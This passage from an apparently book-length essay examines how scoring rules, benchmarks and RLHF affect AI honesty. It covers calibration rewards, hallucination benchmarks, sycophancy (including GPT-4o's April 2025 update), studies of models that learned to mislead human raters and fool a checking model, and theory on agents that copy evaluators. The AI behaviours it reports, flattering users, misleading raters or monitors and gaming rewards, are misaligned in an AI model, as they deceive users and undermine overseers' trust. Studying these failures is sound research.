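Benchmarks influence which models and methods developers choose, though OpenAI's post concedes that they don't cause hallucinations directly. But developers also use the same kind of grading in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) states that almost all successful training of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, bases the reward only on whether the answer is right.

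### Rewarding the true confidence

A penalty of 3 shows only whether a system's confidence is above or below 75 per cent. Developers can learn more by asking for the confidence itself, as long as the system can't gain by misreporting it. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds.

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A system that reports confidence q loses (1 − q)² if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss is

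p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report q affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.16 for an honest report of 0.2, 0.20 for a report of 0, and 0.65 for an overconfident report of 0.9.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the loss is the distance between the report and the outcome, so that a report of 0.2 loses 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If p is 0.2, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.32, but a report of 0 has an expected loss of only 0.2. A system trained this way would learn to claim certainty it doesn't have.

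The Brier score measures much the same thing as average regret in the umbrella example with a varying cost. The agent that gave rain a probability of 0.6 when the true chance was 0.3 had an average regret of 0.045 over all costs from 0 to 1. Its extra Brier loss is (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09, which is exactly twice its average regret. This ratio is the same for an error of any size.

The Brier score has a loophole if it is the whole reward. A system can give an answer that it knows is wrong, report zero confidence and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier loss. The expected reward becomes

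p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when the system gives its most probable answer and reports its true confidence. Even a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.04 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0.

With the logarithmic score, another proper rule, a system can still gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because the penalties have no upper limit. A system that is 50 per cent sure of its answer and says so would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 it would get for giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

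### Calibration before and after post-training

The prediction loss in pretraining is already a logarithmic score, so one would expect pretrained models to be fairly well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after training by reward.

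*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. Two of them, the pretrained version and one trained further on example answers, had learned under a proper scoring rule. They were better calibrated than the third, which had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

The GPT-4 comparison measures how likely the model is to give each option, which may differ from how likely it thinks the option is to be right. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that post-training made these models more confident in falsehoods. Suppose a model correctly estimates that option A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and option B has 40. If it picks each option with those probabilities, it will be right 52 per cent of the time. If it always picks A, it will be right 60 per cent of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes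 the probability of saying A toward 100 per cent, even if the model's estimate hasn't changed. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Tian and others that fits this explanation. In models trained on human ratings, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than the output probabilities.

### Putting confidence into the reward

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions. One copy of the model was rewarded only for right answers. Another also reported its confidence and had the Brier penalty subtracted from its reward. The researchers then tested both copies on HotpotQA and six other question sets, ranging from school mathematics to obscure trivia.

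They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. A calibration error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

| Reward | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tasks: right | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
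| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second model seems to have reported near-certainty in almost every answer. Its calibration error and average Brier loss were both 0.37, the same as for a model that is right 63 per cent of the time and always reports 100 per cent confidence.

The third model was far better calibrated, though much of its gain came from not being overconfident. A model that gave every answer 62 per cent confidence would also be almost perfectly calibrated on this task, with a Brier loss of about 0.24. The third model's loss was 0.21, so its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly.

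The calibration generalised only partly to other subjects. On the six other datasets, the model's calibration error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for right answers, but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. When the researchers sampled several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100 per cent.

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which fell only to 0.34 when the researchers asked it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The Brier-trained model's error was still just 0.09 when they told it to skip this analysis.

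In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and hardly changed accuracy. The researchers also tested a version of the model that had been shown 500 written analyses of uncertainty beforehand. This version was the best calibrated on questions outside mathematics, but it got only 43.8 per cent of them right, compared with 50.9 per cent without the analyses.

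*RL-ARC* (2026) also combines correctness with the Brier score in its reward, but uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

### Frontier models in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from their published scores.

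| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

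The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer test that penalises wrong answers, defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions it doesn't know the answer to. Second-hand figures from the website Live in the Future put this rate at 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The site also says that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, but this is based on a misreading of the rate. The site lists the model's accuracy as 57 per cent, so the 86 per cent applies only to the other 43 per cent of questions. That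 makes 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or about 0.65 for every right one.

*Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) reports a programming test in which models had to speed up code that sometimes needed no improvement. With no stated penalty, they always changed code that needed no improvement. With a stated penalty that made changes worthwhile only above 90 per cent confidence, Claude and GPT models left such code alone 53 per cent of the time and Gemini models 27 per cent. No model left alone code that it could have improved.

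### Saying and believing

A scoring rule can change what a model says without changing what it believes. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, where GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent of the questions right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini seemed to know more, with 20.6 per cent right. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would count, so they should guess if unsure. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5 per cent of the questions and got 21.8 per cent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 per cent.

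The model's weights were the same in both runs, so its standing beliefs were too. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100, but only about 6 of those extra answers were right. Of the answers it had given before, 43 per cent were right. The questions it had earlier declined were therefore mostly ones it couldn't answer.

Training changes a model's weights, so it can change the model's beliefs along with its answers. If training rewards only right answers, the model needs only to identify the most probable one. It earns nothing extra for tracking how probable that answer is, so training may erase the difference between how it represents a slightly favored answer and a nearly certain one.

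Damani and colleagues' results suggest that some of this information survives. On mathematics, the model rewarded only for right answers gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 47 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. A simple probe of the same network's last layer did so 65 per cent of the time, so the network contained some information about its mistakes that its stated confidence didn't reflect. On HotpotQA, the probe's figure was only 55 per cent.

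In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), researchers trained small Llama and Qwen3 models to decline questions on which the models' own signals of uncertainty were high, and the models hallucinated less. Extra drilling on the same questions didn't help, which suggests that the improvement came from declining to answer, not from learning more facts. The method worked about as well as one that used labels showing which answers were wrong. Developers may therefore need to do less checking to teach a model when to decline than to teach it the answers.

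### Should the benchmarks change?

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question. In their 2026 experiment, stating the penalty removed the conflict between accuracy and caution. Under this rule, answering twice improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the models used the second attempt to pick the better answer instead of declining to answer.

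One weakness of their proposal, which they acknowledge, is that people rarely attach penalties to their questions. A model could learn to be cautious when a test announces a penalty and keep guessing when none is mentioned. They suggest also using tests that leave the penalty unstated but set it to suit the context, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Someone would then have to judge how bad each error is.

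Any particular penalty for wrong answers also looks arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues reply that the choice of penalty matters less if the model is told what it is, because one model can then do best under every penalty by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. If the penalty is unstated, a model that answers more often will score higher under some penalties, and one that abstains more often will score higher under others.

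Another worry is that models will refuse too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions, and warns that this can severely limit their usefulness. But penalising wrong answers can still leave a reason to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and a refusal earns 0, a model that is 90 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for answering, so a needless refusal lowers its score.

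OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. On this view, the choice of grading will still matter even with better models and web search, though some hope otherwise. Knowing one's limits can also be easier than knowing the answer, as when a small model that has learned no Māori says so.

Adding a few separate tests for hallucination would be simpler, but Kalai and colleagues think the many accuracy tests would outweigh them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise recommends that the main leaderboards score refusals and check calibration separately, because a model can decline often and still decline the wrong questions. Calibration alone isn't enough either. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

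It is less clear that benchmarks deserve most of the blame. Three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* paper work or have worked for OpenAI, and developers choose their own training rewards. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward with almost no loss of accuracy, without waiting for leaderboards to change. If developers don't do the same because more cautious answers would lower their ranking, then *aim* is in doubt as well as *incentive*, since they want a high accuracy score more than a well-calibrated system.

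Penalties and proper scoring rules also depend on correct marking. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks use language models as evaluators, and that these sometimes accept long wrong answers. A Brier score based on such marks rewards a system for reporting the probability that the evaluator will accept its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct. If the evaluator tends to accept a certain kind of error, the system scores best by stating that error with high confidence.

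## Systems trained on human approval

Many chatbot answers, such as a letter of condolence or advice about a marriage, can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Developers therefore ask people which answers they prefer and train the model to give more answers like those. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of false answers.

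### From ratings to a reward

In a typical version of RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Having people judge every output during training would be too slow and expensive, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual way to turn choices into scores assumes that if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

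1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose a user shows a language model a poor business plan, and 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that praises it to one that points out its flaws. The reward model then scores praise 0.41 higher than criticism. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best strategy multiplies the odds of praise over criticism by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that praised half of all poor plans before this training would then praise 98 per cent of them. Training can therefore turn a small bias among raters into something the model does almost every time.

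Approval also depends on how well people spot mistakes. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval rate = c × h + (1 − c) × f

If half of a system's answers are right, and raters approve 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, they approve 60 per cent overall. Getting ten more answers right in every hundred raises this to 64 per cent. If half the answers are still wrong but raters approve 65 per cent of those because they are more convincing, overall approval rises to 72.5 per cent. Training favours whichever change is easier to find.

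### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for this tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

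OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its published rules for model behaviour, and appeal to users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

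Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separated the causes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

A small change in the relative weights of accuracy and approval can change a system's behaviour abruptly. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0 and 0.9. If accuracy has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, the frank answer earns more reward only when w is above one third. Lowering w from 0.40 to 0.30 therefore makes flattery the better strategy, even though accuracy still has 30% of the weight.

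OpenAI's standard tests before release had generally given good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

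The trial with users was a poor check on the thumbs-up signal because both measured whether users liked the answers. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they judged something else.

OpenAI monitored use of the model over the weekend after the launch and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials looked good.

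In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when bad advice has consequences that people notice. Someone who quits a job after a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan may be pleased that day and angry a year later. It helps less with false beliefs that never cause the user trouble.

### Raters with three minutes

OpenAI published no figures on how the update affected accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both the accuracy of answers and human approval of them. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

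The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

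| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

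Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. In the first, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They still used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazy.

After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the rater's first test. The program written by the model after RLHF passed 26.8 per cent of the full set but passed all of the rater's tests.

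In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind this study and found serious problems. They report that the model was given only the beginning of each passage during training, and they estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they had no way to recognise the right answer.

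They repeated the version that used general preferences, with the full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52 to about 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on details of the set-up other than the shortened passages.

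Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions. The missing passages don't explain the programming result, although the training code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the study shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

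The two studies suggest that training on approval leads to accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the evaluator can recognise it, because being right is then an effective way to win approval. If neither is possible, training can only make the model more persuasive. The original experiment may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary RLHF but a reasonable guide to training on questions that are too hard for both the model and the evaluator.

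### Do beliefs change, or only statements?

A model that praises a bad business plan may have come to believe that the plan is good, or it may only have learned to say so. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term "regressive sycophancy" for cases where a model gives a correct answer, then switches to a wrong one after the user objects. The model has just produced the right answer, and the objection gives it no new information about the subject. This suggests that the model still has the right information when it gives the wrong answer, though it may have been unsure all along.

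*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares what models claim with what they seem to believe. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. In an imaginary online shop, a customer sees only the prices of three products, while the AI assistant also has information about their features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as a certain type of screen. In different versions, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way.

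The table shows how often the assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about whether a product had a feature and recorded the probability it gave each option. After RLHF, the model claimed much more often that products had features, even when it gave this a low probability. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth about the products, rather than confused about them.

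One index of the gap between a model's estimates and its yes-or-no claims is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose the model's estimates for four products are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it says "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others, the index is 0.05. If it says "yes" only to the first and last, its claims have no correlation with its estimates, and the index is 1. A model that systematically says the opposite of what it believes also has a low index, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

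The index can rise even when a model's claims still depend entirely on its estimates. If the model in the example answers "yes" for everything except the product at 0.1, it is following a strict rule, but the index is 0.27. Part of the measured increase may therefore come from a lower threshold for answering "yes", rather than from claims that no longer depend on the model's estimates.

The internal estimates are also outputs of the network, obtained with a different kind of question. RLHF may have changed how the model talks to customers without changing its multiple-choice answers. Still, the estimates show that the network can use the product information for one purpose while ignoring it for another. If a belief has to guide what the system does, it is less clear that the estimate counts as the model's belief, because it guides the multiple-choice answers much more than what the model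 tells customers.

The experiment also tests only short-lived beliefs, since the product information was in the prompt and the model could reread it for every question. We can't tell from it whether years of rewarding agreeable answers about subjects such as diets or investments would change what a model's weights store about them.

Wen and colleagues looked inside their programming model with a probe, the kind of classifier that researchers used to find the Othello board. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, and a similar probe detected those programs almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its faulty programs as faulty, in which case it was mistaken rather than dishonest. It may also have represented them as faulty in a way that the probe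 didn't detect.

### Reasons that follow the reward

A model's written reasoning seems to be better evidence of what it believes. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens to this reasoning when a model's training conflicts with its later instructions. They trained copies of the small model Llama 3 8B Instruct to favour certain answers, then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite. One copy learned to recommend safe options over risky ones, and another learned the reverse. A third learned to prefer immediate rewards, a fourth to prefer delayed rewards, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests.

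As training went on, the models followed the written principles less often and increasingly argued that their preferred answer complied with them. One model, told to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate reward and reasoned that it might not need the larger one in a year. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, or reasoning toward a conclusion chosen in advance. They also found that this reasoning increasingly misled a small model used to check whether the models had followed the principles.

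The copies trained on risky and safe options started from the same model and were trained on the same kinds of choices, but with opposite rewards. Each learned to justify the option its training had favoured. Their written principles also differed, but each copy argued against the spirit of its own principles. Its reasons therefore depended more on its past rewards than on the merits of the choice, so they weren't truth-tracking.

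To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples and gave 46 of them a score within one point of the model's. This agreement supports the scores, but they measure only the written text, not the process that produced it. Howe and Carroll point out that a model could sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning, or write careful reasoning that had nothing to do with its answer.

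The main version of the experiment also made motivated reasoning easier to produce, because the researchers instructed the model to state the answer it thought was right before considering the principles. When they dropped this step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one small model, with simulated rewards that always conflicted with the later principles. A commercial developer's training data would probably conflict with its instructions far less often.

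If the distorted reasoning is sincere, training on approval can corrupt a model's beliefs as well as its statements. Rewarding honesty wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it can lead a model to believe what it is rewarded for saying, the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warned about. The shop experiment shows that training on approval can change a model's claims while the relevant information remains available. No experiment here shows how often beliefs change.

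### Flattery in 2026

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user, and identified those in which people sought personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier detected sycophancy in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

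Anthropic then trained newer models on synthetic examples of relationship guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in this area. It also improved in areas the new examples didn't cover, which is encouraging for *generalisation*. But the company was testing its own product, and its classifier measured how Claude behaved, not whether its beliefs were true. A model could also score well by disagreeing more often, whether or not it was right.

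### Can developers correct the error?

A defender of the guidance argument can reply that sycophancy is a measurement error. Developers wanted good answers but measured approval, and they can fix the problem by measuring better. There is good evidence that they can. Anthropic reduced sycophancy with targeted training, and accuracy in the passage experiment rose when the model and its evaluator had the information they needed.

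Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for correctness, judged by the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. These models became more accurate and misled raters much less than the models trained on the stand-ins for approval. But raters' overall approval increased only slightly or even fell. On the questions, raters often found the explanations unconvincing and were left unsure. A company that chose between these models by asking customers which they liked might pick the less accurate one.

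Commercial incentives cast doubt on *aim* here. Approval is a flawed measure of accuracy, but it is a fairly direct measure of whether people enjoy a product and will keep using it, which companies want. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measurements it takes in trials before a launch, along with thumbs-up ratings and direct comparisons. Usage is therefore one of the things the company considers before releasing a model, but this doesn't show that it trained GPT-4o to keep people talking, and OpenAI doesn't say that it did in either of its accounts.

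Users may not correct the error. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found rare cases where the AI undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people initially rated the conversations positively. Making a model more pleasant may also make it less accurate, judging by the title of an April 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

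A company can also ask directly for misleading answers. When Liang and colleagues told several models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, the models made more unsupported claims and used more empty or evasive language. Only the instructions had changed, so the models' standing beliefs were the same. Better measurement wouldn't help in such a case unless the institution wanted more honest answers.

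On the other hand, OpenAI withdrew its update within days, although the users in its trial had liked it. Its published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and such obvious flattery is embarrassing for a company that wants people to trust its model's answers. Developers do care about more than immediate approval. But this kind of correction works best when the flattery is easy to notice, and a slightly too agreeable model might please users for years without causing a scandal.

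Commercial pressure also favors accuracy more in some subjects than in others. A coding assistant largely has to be accurate to satisfy customers, and developers can grade much of its work as right or wrong without relying on human approval. But when a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault, the user may never find out. Anthropic's high figures for relationships and spirituality fit this pattern, though people may also press harder for agreement on those subjects.

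## Questions whose answers the developers cannot check

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update because people noticed the flattery. Developers can't correct a false answer this way if none of them can tell it is false. They will face more of these answers as AI systems learn things their developers don't know, either by seeing more data or by drawing better conclusions from the same data. A system's true beliefs on such subjects are of little use unless it reports them.

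Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means that the people asking can't observe the answer. To solve it, developers would need a way to train a capable system to report what it believes, even when nobody can check.

### A vault with a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault that contains a diamond to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's defences. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system took a given series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that leaves a fake diamond in front of the camera looks as good as a plan that stops a thief.

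To predict the video, the predictor has to work out what will happen in the room, so its internal state seems to contain information about the fake. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

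Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers in the simple cases, but when a plan makes the video show a diamond that is gone, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the developers mislabel even one training case, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistake.

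Better training data solves only part of the problem. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. A trusted employee exploits one of them and records what really happened, while an observer checks for three others, finds nothing and concludes that all is well. Training on the employee's labels penalises a reporter that copies this observer. But it doesn't penalise a reporter that copies a more thorough observer who checks for all 100, even though that reporter would still be wrong about a trick that no human could understand.

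Christiano and colleagues want training methods that would still work for systems far more capable than people, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that human simulators are likely. The researchers find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, but relying on that would be unwise without knowing how likely a human simulator is.

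### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem mathematically, using the same kind of causal model as the theorem that low regret requires a causal world model. An agent observes some variables and answers questions about others. Its answer is honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable, even if the agent is quite uncertain. For example, if the agent thinks the chances of rain, snow and sunshine are 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the honest answer is "rain".

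Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to show how honest answers can be false. The first relies on assistants who are right about offside 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, he lacks the correct information and honestly repeats their mistake. The second gets correct information from assistants who are never wrong, but he ignores it and honestly makes a bad call because he falsely believes someone has bribed them.

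Their positive result covers agents with neither problem. It assumes that the agent's observations determine the answer, so that a perfect reasoner would be certain of it. It also assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible after every relevant change to its environment, which it can do only if its causal model is nearly correct. Once the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always the true answer, so honesty and truthfulness coincide.

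The proof depends on the agent's errors shrinking with its regret. Suppose the error in any of its probabilities is at most ten times its regret. A perfect reasoner would give the true answer a probability of 1, so an agent with a regret below 0.05 gives it more than 0.5, and every other answer is less probable. The agent reports only its best guess, so it reports the true answer even if it isn't certain.

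If such an agent is honest, its developers learn the truth even about things they can't observe. But the conditions are demanding. The first referee never meets them, no matter how capable he is, because his assistants are sometimes wrong. The result also applies only to decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment.

An infallible check on every answer would encourage honesty on many more questions. If a referee's calls are all checked and he is 60 per cent sure that a player was offside, he does best to call offside, since he will be right 60 per cent of the time. The Brier score, which grades probability forecasts, also encourages honesty when someone later learns the outcome. But developers who use a system need honest answers even when nobody will ever learn the outcome and no reward follows. Whether the system gives them depends on how its training generalises.

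### Two code reviewers

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem of generalisation with an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct and a human engineer who scores its judgements. Suppose the training set has 1,000 simple pieces of code and the engineer is right about all of them. An agent that reports whether the code is correct would give the same 1,000 answers, and earn the same reward, as an agent that reports what the engineer would think.

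The developers then give both agents 100 harder programs, 20 of which have faults that the engineer would miss. One of the 20 handles payments and charges a customer twice if two orders arrive at the same instant. The honest agent rejects all 20, and the copying agent approves them. If the engineer scores this test too, the copying agent gets 100 out of 100 and the honest agent gets 80.

Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee an honest agent. Whenever the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some situation outside it, an agent that copies the evaluator does as well in training as an honest one. A training method that doesn't favor either agent may then produce the one that copies.

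Developers can sometimes get around this problem by observing more. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. Similarly, the engineer could run the payment program with thousands of simulated customers and watch for double charges. Each such check rules out some copying agents, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever observe everything they want to ask about.

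Their other negative result is that if an evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward copies the evaluator and is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

For example, suppose the agent is certain that a program charges some customers twice, but the engineer notices such faults only 20 per cent of the time. Calling the program faulty earns 0.2 points on average and calling it correct earns 0.8, so the agent gets the most reward by lying. If the engineer noticed 70 per cent of these faults, honesty would earn 0.7 and be the best policy. Honesty would also be the best policy if the engineer misjudged a random tenth of all programs, because the agent couldn't predict which ones. So evaluators can make mistakes, as long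 as they are right more often than wrong on each kind of question.

Strictly, the theorem applies only to agents that get the maximum score. If one program in 1,000 has this fault, an agent that is always honest loses an average of 0.0006 points per program. The taxi networks kept their false streets because these hurt their training performance so little. An honest agent might stay honest for the same reason, but developers could hardly rely on that.

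### Dishonest but not mistaken

The copying agent in the proof has a correct model of its environment. It knows that the payment program is faulty and that the engineer will approve it. The theorems are therefore a more direct problem for checking honest answers and getting them to generalise than for true belief. An AI system could have largely true beliefs, as the guidance argument concludes, and still mislead everyone who asked it a hard question.

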